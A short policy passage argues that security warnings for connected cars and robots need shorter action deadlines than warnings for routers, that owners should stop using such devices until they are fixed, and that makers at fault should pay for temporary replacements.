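Physical danger justifies giving owners less time to act after a warning. Fourteen days is reasonable for dealing with a router that sends unwanted traffic, but far too long to keep using a car or robot that an intruder could use to hurt someone. The notice should tell the owner to stop using the machine, or the dangerous function, until there is a fix. If the flaw is the maker's fault, the maker should pay for a temporary replacement, because a family that needs its car to get to work will otherwise be tempted to keep driving it.
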